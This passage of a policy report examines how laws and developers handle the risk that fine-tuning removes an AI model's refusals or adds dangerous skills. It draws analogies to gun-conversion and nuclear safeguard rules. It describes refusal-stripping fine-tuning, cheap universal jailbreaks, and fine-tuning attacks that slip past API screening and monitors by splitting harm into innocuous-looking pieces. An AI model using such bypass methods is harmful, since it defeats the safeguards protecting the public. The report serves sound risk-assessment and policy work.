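California nearly adopted a law that would have made the original developer responsible for cheap modifications to its model. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less computation was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have had duties concerning it.

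The computation threshold was 30% of the amount that defined a covered model, similar to the EU's one-third, but the rules below it differed. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including those made by others.

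Critics thought the bill asked too much, especially of developers that publish weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model. But the bill required reasonable care, which doesn't mean predicting every use. Removing refusals was by then a well-known attack that a developer could easily test for. Li's objection is stronger when someone modifies a model using rare data or expertise that the developer couldn't have anticipated.

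Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main complaint was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The larger developers decide which modifications are substantial, but their frameworks must explain how they decide.

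These provisions cover the developer's own modifications. An outsider who tunes a downloaded model has no duties under SB 53 unless their own training used enough computation to make them a frontier developer. The law also doesn't explicitly require the original developer to test what outsiders could make. It arguably does so indirectly, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm from deployment. It is foreseeable that outsiders will cheaply remove a model's refusals. But a company whose framework left out fine-tuning would have a reasonable defense, since the law lets it choose its own methods of assessment.

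New York's RAISE Act was more explicit at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe how they would test whether somebody could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and made it depend much more on what each company puts in its own framework. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

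Federal policy has so far added little on fine-tuning. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details, so the public can't tell whether testers may fine-tune the models. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its first deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), give six companies until the end of December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Those steps don't address later modification, but minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, still could.

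### Who has to assess a dangerous version?

If a company publishes a model's weights, someone else may be able to cheaply fine-tune the model into something dangerous. The table shows who must assess that possibility under each set of rules, and who is responsible if the modification is very large.

| Rules | Status | Cheap modification | Very large modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and guidelines | The AI Act is in force; the Code is voluntary and the guidelines aren't binding | The original developer, before release, if a relevant attacker could do it | The modifier, above about a third of the original computation |
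| NIST AI 800-1 | Unfinished and voluntary | Mainly the original developer | Mainly the original developer |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | The original developer | The modifier, above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody explicitly | The modifier, if its own computation exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | The original developer | The original developer, and the modifier if it meets the law's own thresholds |

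Making the original developer responsible is the only approach likely to work against deliberate attackers. The developer can at least decide not to publish the weights, whereas a terrorist who fine-tunes a model in private won't submit a risk assessment to EU regulators. Somebody who never puts the modified model on the market also isn't a provider under the AI Act, however much computation the modification took.

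The developer's assessment covers what people might do to a model, but it can't cover every version they actually make. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify a model can make rules on the original developer ineffective by improving the model's capabilities or weakening its safety features. The paper considers placing duties directly on those who modify models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise argues that current governance isn't equipped for open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove.

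Direct duties would make the most difference for modifiers who mean no harm. The biology start-up in METR's example, which publishes a retrained open-weight model, knows what is in its data, can test the new version, and would probably obey a rule requiring it to do so. The original developer may have tested a version tuned on public biology data, but it has never seen the start-up's data. If the start-up uses a tenth of the original computation, it will normally fall below the EU's one-third threshold, and SB 53 won't apply to it. Liability law might still give it a reason to test the model before publishing it.

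## Should a hosted model be judged by its worst fine-tuned version?

A developer can't control how a start-up retrains a model it has downloaded, but it keeps some control over customers who fine-tune a hosted model. The reasons for judging open-weight models by their worst fine-tuned versions therefore don't automatically apply to hosted ones. Murphy and colleagues think the same standard should cover both. Their argument is easier to assess with its premises set out.

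### The argument

Premise 1: If a developer sells fine-tuning of a model, malicious customers can order modified versions of it.

Premise 2: Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals at little cost to its ability.

Premise 3: The developer's screening doesn't reliably stop customers from obtaining such versions.

Premise 4: If releasing a model foreseeably gives attackers a more dangerous version of it, the developer should judge the release by that version.

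Conclusion: A developer should judge a hosted model that customers can fine-tune by its worst fine-tuned version.

The version that attackers obtain is the "evil twin", which Murphy and colleagues describe as usable for any malicious purpose "within its capabilities". Because of that limit, the evil twin of a model with little knowledge of biology is no help to a bioterrorist. Murphy and colleagues want developers to produce a formal assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

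The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 show only that attackers can get something like a helpful-only version. The conclusion about the worst fine-tuned version also requires that customers can teach a model dangerous skills. Developers can hardly deny that fine-tuning can teach new skills, because they advertise this when they sell it. But there is little evidence that it can teach dangerous ones. OpenAI's own biology and hacking training added little to gpt-oss, and a customer would also have to get the training data past screening.

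Stanford HAI makes a related point about consistency. OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 weren't high-risk if their providers ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for possible misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it. That rating depends on guardrails, which customers can remove with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sells. A developer that sells such a service therefore can't justify a low rating by the model's refusals. The rating may still be right for other reasons. GPT-3.5, for example, probably couldn't have helped much with a biological weapon even without refusals.

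Both theory and experiment support Premise 3. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a provider can't rely on checking training examples or answers one at a time, because every item in an attack may be harmless on its own. Their attacks on OpenAI's service produced answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. The attacks also evaded a stronger monitor that the researchers had built, which caught other fine-tuning attacks.

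The auditor built by Egler and colleagues examines the whole fine-tuning job. It caught 56.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and allowing a rate of 5% raised that only to 60.1%. If a provider ran 100,000 jobs a year and 100 were malicious, the auditor at the 1% setting would catch about 56 attacks, miss 44 and flag 999 harmless jobs, so about 95% of the flagged jobs would be harmless. These rates are rough, because the false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models and the researchers chose attacks that already get past ordinary screening. A provider would catch more of the clumsy attacks.

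Premise 1 is false for a hosted model that outsiders can't fine-tune. Someone could still steal the model or find a dangerous prompt that testers missed. These risks are good reasons to run the fine-tuning test anyway, but weak reasons to withhold the model.

### Measuring the worst version and letting it decide

A developer can measure the worst fine-tuned version without basing the release decision on that result alone. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first assesses a model's inherent risk, meaning how far it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. If the model reaches a capability threshold, Google then assesses the residual risk with safeguards in place and bases the deployment decision on that. OpenAI similarly uses two separate reports, describing a model's abilities in a Capabilities Report and the case for its protections in a Safeguards Report.

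Premise 4 treats these steps as one. Many critics could accept the test and dispute only what the developer should do with the result. Others think the test isn't worth running. That position is harder to defend, because even a company that relies on its safeguards has to know what they are guarding.

### Capability is not risk

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) dispute premise 4 in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that danger depends on the setting in which people use a model. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, and a model that writes the email can't see where the link leads. To avoid ever helping with phishing, it would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in the scanners that already filter email.

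A company that hosts a model can also monitor its customers. A refusal has to be based on one request, but an investigator can review hundreds from the same account, along with later evidence such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people from misuse. Google lists user verification and account moderation among its possible safeguards. A harmful fine-tuned version is much less dangerous if only identified customers can use it, under supervision, than if anybody can download it.

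This seems right, and it defeats premise 4 as worded. How much the host's supervision lowers the risk depends on the kind of harm. Supervision should work well against misuse that takes many requests over several weeks, such as a long fraud. It will work badly if an attacker needs only a few answers about a pathogen, because suspending the account doesn't take the answers back.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a bioterrorist's hardest problems are practical, such as obtaining materials and keeping cells alive, so the attacker would have to keep coming back with questions. But they also say that most of those questions would be about synthetic biology in general. That makes it hard for a model to refuse them, and would also make it hard for a host to notice the attacker.

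Fine-tuning can also undermine the supervision. Some of the models that Egler and colleagues tested answered harmful requests only in a disguised form, and the attacks by Davies and colleagues used answers that individually looked innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had reliable evidence of how well developers' monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen replied to their essay that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

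The host's controls therefore justify discounting the danger of the worst fine-tuned version, but the host should have to demonstrate how large the discount should be. That version is still worth measuring, because a developer who doesn't know how dangerous it is can't say how good the monitoring has to be.

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls, and a bypass, once shared, will keep working indefinitely, as FAR.AI points out in its *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The only remaining defenses are further downstream, such as email scanners, which work equally well whether the attacker used an open-weight or a hosted model.

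### Any model becomes dangerous with enough training

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testers shouldn't expect to learn whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse, because with enough data and computation somebody could make almost any model dangerous. Premise 4 therefore seems to rule out almost all models.

Fixing a fine-tuning budget, as R(M, B) does, meets that objection. The choice of budget is partly arbitrary, since sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of ten. But developers already make similar choices about attackers. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI could have drawn that line elsewhere, but that doesn't make the threshold useless.

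Setting the budget is easier for a hosted model than for open weights, because the developer controls part of it through the service's limits on data and training methods.

Even with a fixed budget, we can't always learn much about a model from a high score. Suppose an attacker with $1 million could bring any of a dozen available models to the same level of skill in biology. Most of the danger would then come from the attacker's data and expertise, and withholding one of the twelve models would make little difference. This argument about marginal risk also applies at much smaller budgets.

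### Attackers have cheaper routes

If an attacker can get the same help without fine-tuning, selling fine-tuning adds little danger. FAR.AI, which produced the "evil twin" paper, has since published some of the best evidence for this objection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fine-tuning one of the closed models that Murphy and colleagues attacked cost about $50, so at these prices an attacker would save little by fine-tuning instead of using prompts.

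Safeguards on open-weight models can be just as easy to bypass. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used the same short piece of text each time, without needing to change the weights.

However, the objection depends on the other safeguards being weak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Suppose a developer sold fine-tuning of an equally well-defended model, and a $50 job removed the refusals. The attacker's cost could fall by more than 99%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because filters outside the weights would still provide some protection, and because a skilled attacker may find a jailbreak for less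 than FAR.AI's estimate. Even so, a fine-tuning service adds more risk when the developer has defended the model better against prompts.

An attacker can also switch to another model. FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. Developers use the same point to defend their own releases. Google considers whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards, because its own release would then be less likely to add much risk. Moonshot has a similar aim for open weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, the company removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so as not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

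Such comparisons need the right baseline. If Moonshot's "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, the company could publish a model that matched the best of them at hacking and still meet its aim, even though attackers can use the American models only with safeguards in place. Google's comparison is better because it covers the other models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

Even with a good baseline, a model's marginal risk is low only if the baseline includes an equally capable model. In tests by the British and American institutes, published by NIST, Kimi K3 got much less far into a simulated attack than the most capable American models. An attacker who could fine-tune one of those American models would gain far more than they could get from Kimi K3. Marginal risk is therefore a good defense for models well behind the frontier, but not for the leading ones.

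Developers also have to make the comparison separately for each harm. A study involving Narayanan and Kapoor found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. The cybersecurity finding dates from 2024 and needs to be retested, because open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

A baseline that moves with each release also lets small increases in risk compound, as Tse and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases makes a serious attack 5% more likely than before, together they make it 63% more likely (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though each developer can truthfully say that it added little risk.

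One remedy is to measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline for High in biology is the tools available in 2021, and Google's baseline for its misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI. Reckless releases by competitors then don't lower a model's rating. Other companies' releases matter only later, when the developer decides how much protection a model with that rating needs. At that stage, low marginal risk may still be a reason to release the model.

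### The time, expense and danger of the test

Someone could accept all four premises and still object that training a separate version of every model for each danger would take too long and cost too much. This objection is in line with OpenAI's case for quicker tests.

Most of the expense comes from training a model on dangerous subjects. Removing refusals can take less than an hour, so a lack of time is not a reasonable excuse for skipping that part. OpenAI's framework offers a possible compromise for the rest, with quick automated tests for every release and occasional, slower "deep dives" to check whether the quick tests can be trusted.

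A developer could include task-specific fine-tuning in its occasional in-depth evaluations. If fine-tuning raised a model's score on a dangerous task by six points, the developer could add six points and a safety margin to the scores of minor updates until the next in-depth evaluation. If a new model were much more capable or a better training method appeared, the six points might no longer be accurate and the developer would have to measure again. So time and expense are a fair objection to fine-tuning every minor update, but not to fine-tuning each major model. The objection is weak for open-weight models, because a few weeks' delay matters little before a release that nobody can reverse.

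Building the worst version may also be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favor testing with strong attack tools but acknowledge that making them raises ethical problems. A thief might steal the specialized model or the data used to train it. A model can also do harm during the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

If testers have only removed a model's refusals, the theft of that version adds little danger, since anyone who could steal it could probably steal the original and remove the refusals cheaply. A version with added skills is more dangerous. If the training added almost nothing, as in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a thief would gain little over the original. If it added a lot, the developer has learned something important and can delete the weights once it has the scores. The training data may need more protection than the model, because a thief could use it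 to train any open-weight model.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, computer security professionals have generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have attack tools than for only attackers to have them. That may not hold in biology. Google notes that defenses against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build, whereas automated defense may offset part of the danger from hacking. Testers in biology therefore have more reason to keep both their methods and their models secret.

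Developers have an incentive to accept this objection. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, a company that builds a powerful attack it can't prevent has to admit it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks, so it would rather not find out. They recommend that outsiders lead the testing. That would improve the incentives, but it would also give more people access to dangerous versions, so only a few testers with very good security should have them.

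### Likely harms and useful customization

R(M, B) does not reflect how rarely anyone builds the worst version. Most customers have ordinary reasons for fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues mention adapting models to neglected languages and specialised professional tasks, and one of the five harmless jobs in Egler and colleagues' experiment trained a model on Kashmiri. If a model is judged by its worst version, the possibility of one bioterrorist could deprive Kashmiri speakers of a useful model. A developer preoccupied with bioterrorism may also neglect more common harms, such as a school's AI tutor accidentally losing its refusals. Google says that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact and should balance safety with innovation.

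But expected harm depends on severity as well as frequency. A harm that is 1,000 times rarer than another but 10,000 times worse causes ten times as much expected harm. A proportionate assessment may therefore be close to a worst-case one for mass-casualty weapons, but it won't be for phishing, where judging the model by its worst version would sacrifice a lot of useful work to prevent modest harm. The developer can catch the accidental harms by also testing typical fine-tuned versions.

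Even if fine-tuning could make a hosted model dangerous, the developer can still release the model and restrict only the fine-tuning. With open weights, the developer doesn't have that option, because anyone who downloads the model for translation can also use it for biology.

The benefits of customization may also be greater with open weights. For example, users can keep sensitive data on their own premises and work without an internet connection. Google would accept weaker security for a dangerous model's weights if it judged that the benefits of releasing them openly outweighed the risks. The loss of these benefits is therefore a serious objection to basing the decision to release weights solely on the worst version. But a developer still needs to measure that version, because it can't judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks without estimating the risks.

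### Who should answer for the modification?

If a customer trains a model to help with a weapon, the customer is to blame, and it may seem unfair to count the result against the developer. Fei-Fei Li made part of this argument when she criticized SB 1047 on the grounds that no developer can predict every use of its model. This is an objection to premise 4, because those who raise it accept that the dangerous version exists but deny that the developer should have to account for it.

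A risk assessment, though, predicts harm rather than assigning blame. A bank can hold robbers entirely responsible for robbery and still need to know how strong its vault is. Li's point is a reason to leave rare data and expertise out of the fine-tuning budget, but the developer still has to account for the removal of refusals.

The "least cost avoider" principle assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to support monitoring and reporting standards for anyone who hosts a model, open or closed. With hosted fine-tuning, that party is usually the developer, who can see the training data and test the result. This is especially clear when a customer weakens a model's safety training by accident, because the customer may not know it has happened.

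Someone who runs a downloaded model privately has no host, so the original developer can prevent harm most easily, by testing the model before publishing it and withholding the weights if the results are bad enough.

### Which objections survive

| Objection | What it opposes | Open-weight models | Hosted models with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is not risk | Letting the worst version decide | Fails, except for defenses outside the model, such as email scanners | Survives as far as the host can show that its controls work |
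| Any model becomes dangerous with enough training | Both measuring and deciding | Fails once the assessor states a budget | Fails once the assessor states a budget |
| Attackers have cheaper routes | Letting the worst version decide | Survives if equally dangerous models are already available to attackers | Survives for weakly defended models and those well behind the frontier |
| Testing is slow and expensive | Measuring | Fails, because the release is permanent | Survives against fine-tuning every minor update |
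| The test version is a hazard | Measuring | Calls for secrecy and security | Calls for secrecy and security |
| Worst cases crowd out likely harms and useful customization | Letting the worst version decide | Survives as a benefit to weigh against the risk | Survives for modest harms; for severe ones the developer can restrict fine-tuning |
| The modifier should answer | Letting the worst version decide | Fails against attackers whom nobody can identify | Mostly fails, because the host does the training |

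If outsiders can fine-tune a major model, none of these objections is a good reason not to measure the worst version they could produce. The remaining disagreement over open weights is about what attackers can already get elsewhere and how much the public gains from the release. With hosted models, people mainly disagree about how much credit the developer deserves for its controls.

Premise 4 therefore needs an amendment. A developer should judge a release by the most dangerous version that the release foreseeably gives attackers, and give credit only for protections it can demonstrate. A developer can apply this to a hosted model in at least two ways.

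### Judging by the versions customers can reach

A developer could judge a hosted model by the most dangerous version that customers could obtain through the service within a stated budget. Its testers would pose as customers, uploading data with the screening switched on and keeping to the service's limits on size and method. Murphy and colleagues attacked commercial services in much this way. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, trained gpt-oss directly, as anyone with the weights could.

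Under this approach, the developer gets credit for screening only if it works. Outsiders can also check the resulting claim, for example that no tester with $10,000 and a month got a copy above the threshold. The result is still a lower bound on what attackers could achieve because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one route that defenders haven't blocked.

The main fault of judging a hosted model by its worst fine-tuned version is that the test ignores whatever happens after the customer gets the copy. If one dangerous version slips through, the model fails the test, even if the host would have noticed the customer's first suspicious request and closed the account.

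### Judging the service with its safeguards

A developer could instead estimate how much harm the whole service would allow. If the attackers are independent, a rough figure for the number of successful attacks a year is

N × s × m

where N is the number of attackers who try, s is the chance that one of them gets a dangerous copy past the screening, and m is the chance that an attacker with such a copy does harm before the host intervenes. Suppose that 20 attackers try each year, the screening misses 44% of them, and the monitoring stops 90% of the rest in time. The service would then allow 20 × 0.44 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9 successful attacks a year.

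Most people would tolerate that rate for phishing, but nobody would if each success were an epidemic. To keep the rate to one success in a thousand years, the developer would need s × m to be 0.00005, almost 900 times lower than in the example. The worst version still matters on this approach, because its abilities determine how bad a success could be and so how good the safeguards have to be.

The calculation can easily understate the risk. An attacker the host turns away may open another account, and with three independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one copy past the screening rises from 44% to 82%. The safeguards may also fail together, since a disguise that gets past the screening may get past the monitoring as well. If half the attackers who beat the screening also escaped the monitoring, m would be 0.5, and the expected number of successes would be five times as high.

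The assurance case that Murphy and colleagues ask for amounts to setting both s and m at 1. That is the safest assumption, but no highly capable model could meet a standard based on it. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability Critical, so the company could hardly show that Astra would be harmless if every safeguard failed. Applied strictly, the standard would forbid providers from selling fine-tuning of any such model, however good their controls were.

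Google and OpenAI already judge hosted models with their safeguards in place. For hosted fine-tuning, this seems the better approach in principle because it counts everything that affects the harm, but it needs measured values of s and m for the attackers who matter. Egler and colleagues estimate s for one experimental auditor, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for m. If a developer publishes neither value, outsiders have no grounds to assume that either is much below 1, so they should judge the service by the worst version its customers can reach.

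## How does the law treat products that are easily converted?

Buyers can also convert guns, nuclear fuel and factory machines into something more dangerous. The law has dealt with that problem for decades, based on either how hard the conversion is or what the maker could have foreseen. No court or regulator seems to have applied the gun or nuclear rules to fine-tuning, so the comparisons with AI models are this report's own inferences unless attributed to a named writer.

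### Guns that "may readily be converted"

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, American gun makers and dealers must get licenses, put serial numbers on guns, keep sales records and run background checks on buyers. The Act covers any weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. It specifically includes starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events.

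Companies later began selling kits of parts that people could assemble into guns at home. Some sellers claimed that the kits weren't firearms and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and over 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded with a new rule, *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022). It extended the Act's requirements to kits that buyers can readily complete, and to unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism.

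According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms*, "readily" describes a process that is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the quickest or easiest. ATF lists eight factors to consider, and most have a close counterpart in fine-tuning.

| Factor | Question about a gun | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the work take? | Hours spent preparing and training |
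| Ease | How difficult is it? | Whether a published method works without changes |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skills does it take? | Machine-learning skill and knowledge of the dangerous subject |
| Equipment | What tools does it take? | Chips, or an account with a fine-tuning service |
| Parts | Does it need other parts, and are they easy to get? | Training data |
| Expense | How much does it cost? | The price of computation, data and labor |
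| Scope | How much of the object has to change? | How much ability the training has to add |
| Feasibility | Would the work damage the object or make it malfunction? | Whether the tuned model keeps its general ability |

A developer that reported an attacker's budget only in dollars and hours would leave out feasibility, which includes whether the model still works after the attack. An attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests but ruins its reasoning is like a conversion that leaves a gun unable to fire. *TamperBench* accounts for this by rejecting modified models that lose too much general ability.

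### The Supreme Court's yardstick

Gun makers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion focuses on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit assembled a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos.

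Gorsuch used the starter gun to work out what "readily" means. A starter gun generally can't fire bullets when sold, because the maker blocks the barrel. Congress must therefore have included it because people can readily convert it. According to an earlier case, somebody without specialized knowledge can convert one in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so it also qualified.

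This reasoning establishes that the Act covers one product, but not how much harder a conversion could be before the Act stopped applying. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left the harder cases for later. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried that honest sellers might not know whether the Act covered their products. He was somewhat reassured that the government can punish licensing, record-keeping and serial-number violations only if they are willful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a company in doubt can send its product to ATF for classification.

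AI regulators could use a yardstick too, such as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They would treat a model as already dangerous if someone could make it seriously dangerous with no more effort than that attack took. They could do this without agreeing on the maximum effort that should count. In harder cases, a developer could ask a government testing institute for a ruling before release, as gun makers ask ATF.

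ATF's choice of tester is also relevant to AI models. Machine-learning researchers carried out most published fine-tuning attacks, so the reported costs may not reflect what a novice would spend. Researchers could test this by asking people with no machine-learning experience to fine-tune a model for a harmless skill, using public instructions, and recording how many succeed. The result would matter most for hosted models, since novices can download open-weight models that experts have already modified.

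The Gun Control Act also requires that the object already be a weapon before conversion. Gorsuch's opinion excludes industrial tools and toy guns, although some of them can expel a projectile with an explosive. A general-purpose language model is more like an industrial tool than a disassembled rifle, because its makers intend it for ordinary work. A strict application of the gun analogy would therefore favor judging most models as released. But industrial tools can do only limited harm, so a better comparison for models that might help cause mass deaths is nuclear fuel, which inspectors monitor even when its purpose is peaceful.

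### Restoring and converting

The National Firearms Act of 1934 regulates machine guns more strictly than ordinary guns. Its definition of a machine gun includes weapons that can be "readily restored" to automatic fire. "Restored" most naturally means giving a weapon back an ability it once had, while converting a weapon can give it an ability it never had.

The challengers in *VanDerStok* feared that the government would use ATF's reasoning to classify the AR-15, a semiautomatic rifle, as a machine gun, because people can convert its receiver for use in one. The government replied that AR-15 receivers don't qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court called the fears misplaced and said that its reading of the 1968 Act did not give ATF that power.

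A similar distinction would help with AI models. An attacker who strips a model's refusals restores a willingness to comply that the developer trained away. An attacker who recovers knowledge that an unlearning method failed to remove is also restoring the model, but one who teaches biology to a model whose developer filtered the subject out of its training data is converting it. The developer seems more responsible for a restored model, since all of the model's dangerous ability came from the developer's own training. Counting only restorations resembles the view that assessors should count only the removal of refusals, but it would also include the recovery of knowledge that the developer tried to erase.

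Courts have sometimes measured the difficulty of a conversion by the hours it takes. The Heritage Foundation's *The ATF Moves To Unilaterally Define What a Gun Is*, a critique by a conservative think tank, calls the eight-factor test "incredibly vague". It notes that the cases ATF cites put the limit between eight hours in a machine shop and the work of a master gunsmith with tens of thousands of dollars of specialized equipment. The eight-hour figure comes from *United States v. Smith*, a 1973 case about a disabled machine gun.

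Making a helpful-only GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, so by this measure it was an easy conversion. The biology training in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours. But neither time is comparable to a gunsmith's eight hours, because a gunsmith has to work throughout, while someone fine-tuning a model can start the job and leave it running. The attacker can also rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. The best counterpart to a gunsmith's labor is the time a person spends finding data, choosing settings and checking the result.

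### California's ban on convertible pistols

In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 1127, which bars licensed dealers from selling certain pistols that buyers can easily turn into machine guns. According to the NRA (2025), the gun-rights group that sued three days later, the law applies to semiautomatic pistols with a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar that people can readily convert by hand or with common household tools. The Firearms Policy Coalition (2026), another group challenging the law, says nearly every Glock and Glock-style pistol on the market has this part.

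Fully automatic guns were already illegal in most circumstances, as CalMatters points out. California has therefore restricted a legal product because of an illegal change that some buyers make to it. Naming a physical part gives dealers a clearer test than weighing eight factors, but the ban would miss a pistol that is just as easy to convert through another mechanism. An AI rule could similarly name a feature, such as the lack of any filtering for hazardous biology in the training data. Inspectors could check that fairly easily, but the rule would cover small models too weak to use the information and miss models that are dangerous only in hacking.

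A July 2025 version of the bill would also have required gun companies' "reasonable controls" to include measures to prevent people from installing and using converters (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1127*, 2025). The equivalent for an AI developer would be a duty to improve tamper resistance or to screen fine-tuning jobs.

The ban took effect on 1 July 2026. The Justice Department (2026) sued California the same day, arguing that the state couldn't ban the most popular type of handgun in America. In August, gun-rights groups asked a federal court to suspend the ban while their own case, *Renna v. Bonta*, continued (HuntingLife, *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in CA Glock Ban Lawsuit*, 2026). The groups argue in part that the ban burdens many lawful owners to stop a few criminals, much as supporters of open weights object to judging a model by its worst possible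 user.

Governments have also sued Glock itself. Chicago did so in March 2024, and New Jersey and Minnesota followed that December. All three alleged that the company kept selling a design it knew people could easily convert. These suits depend on what the company knew and could have changed, as well as on how easy the conversion is.

### Conversion time for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect whether a country is diverting material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Inspectors use conversion time to decide how quickly they need to detect a diversion. The table also gives the agency's traditional detection goals, which help determine how often it inspects.

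| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Their unused compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals don't always provide a warning in time. A country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the components in 10 days, almost three weeks before the next monthly inspection would reveal the loss.

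The IAEA also considers quantity. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that somebody might be able to make a bomb from, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235.

In estimating conversion times, the agency assumes that all the necessary facilities exist, that the country has already tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. When the agency studies how a country could obtain material for a bomb, it doesn't consider whether the country intends to.

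This opponent is much stronger than the novice in ATF's test, and the stakes seem to justify the difference. In fine-tuning, a fully prepared attacker would already have the dangerous training data and working settings, and would pay only for the computation. That assumption is realistic for open weights once somebody has published the data.

Regulators can also guard against conversion without banning the original product. Under the IAEA's rules, countries may use low-enriched uranium in power reactors if they accept inspections. Similarly, a company that hosts a model could review each customer's fine-tuning often enough to catch a dangerous project before it is finished. A monthly review would be too slow if a customer needed three weeks of training jobs to reach a capability threshold.

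Inspection doesn't work for open weights, because nobody can inspect the computers of everyone who has downloaded a model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place.

### When a buyer removes the guard

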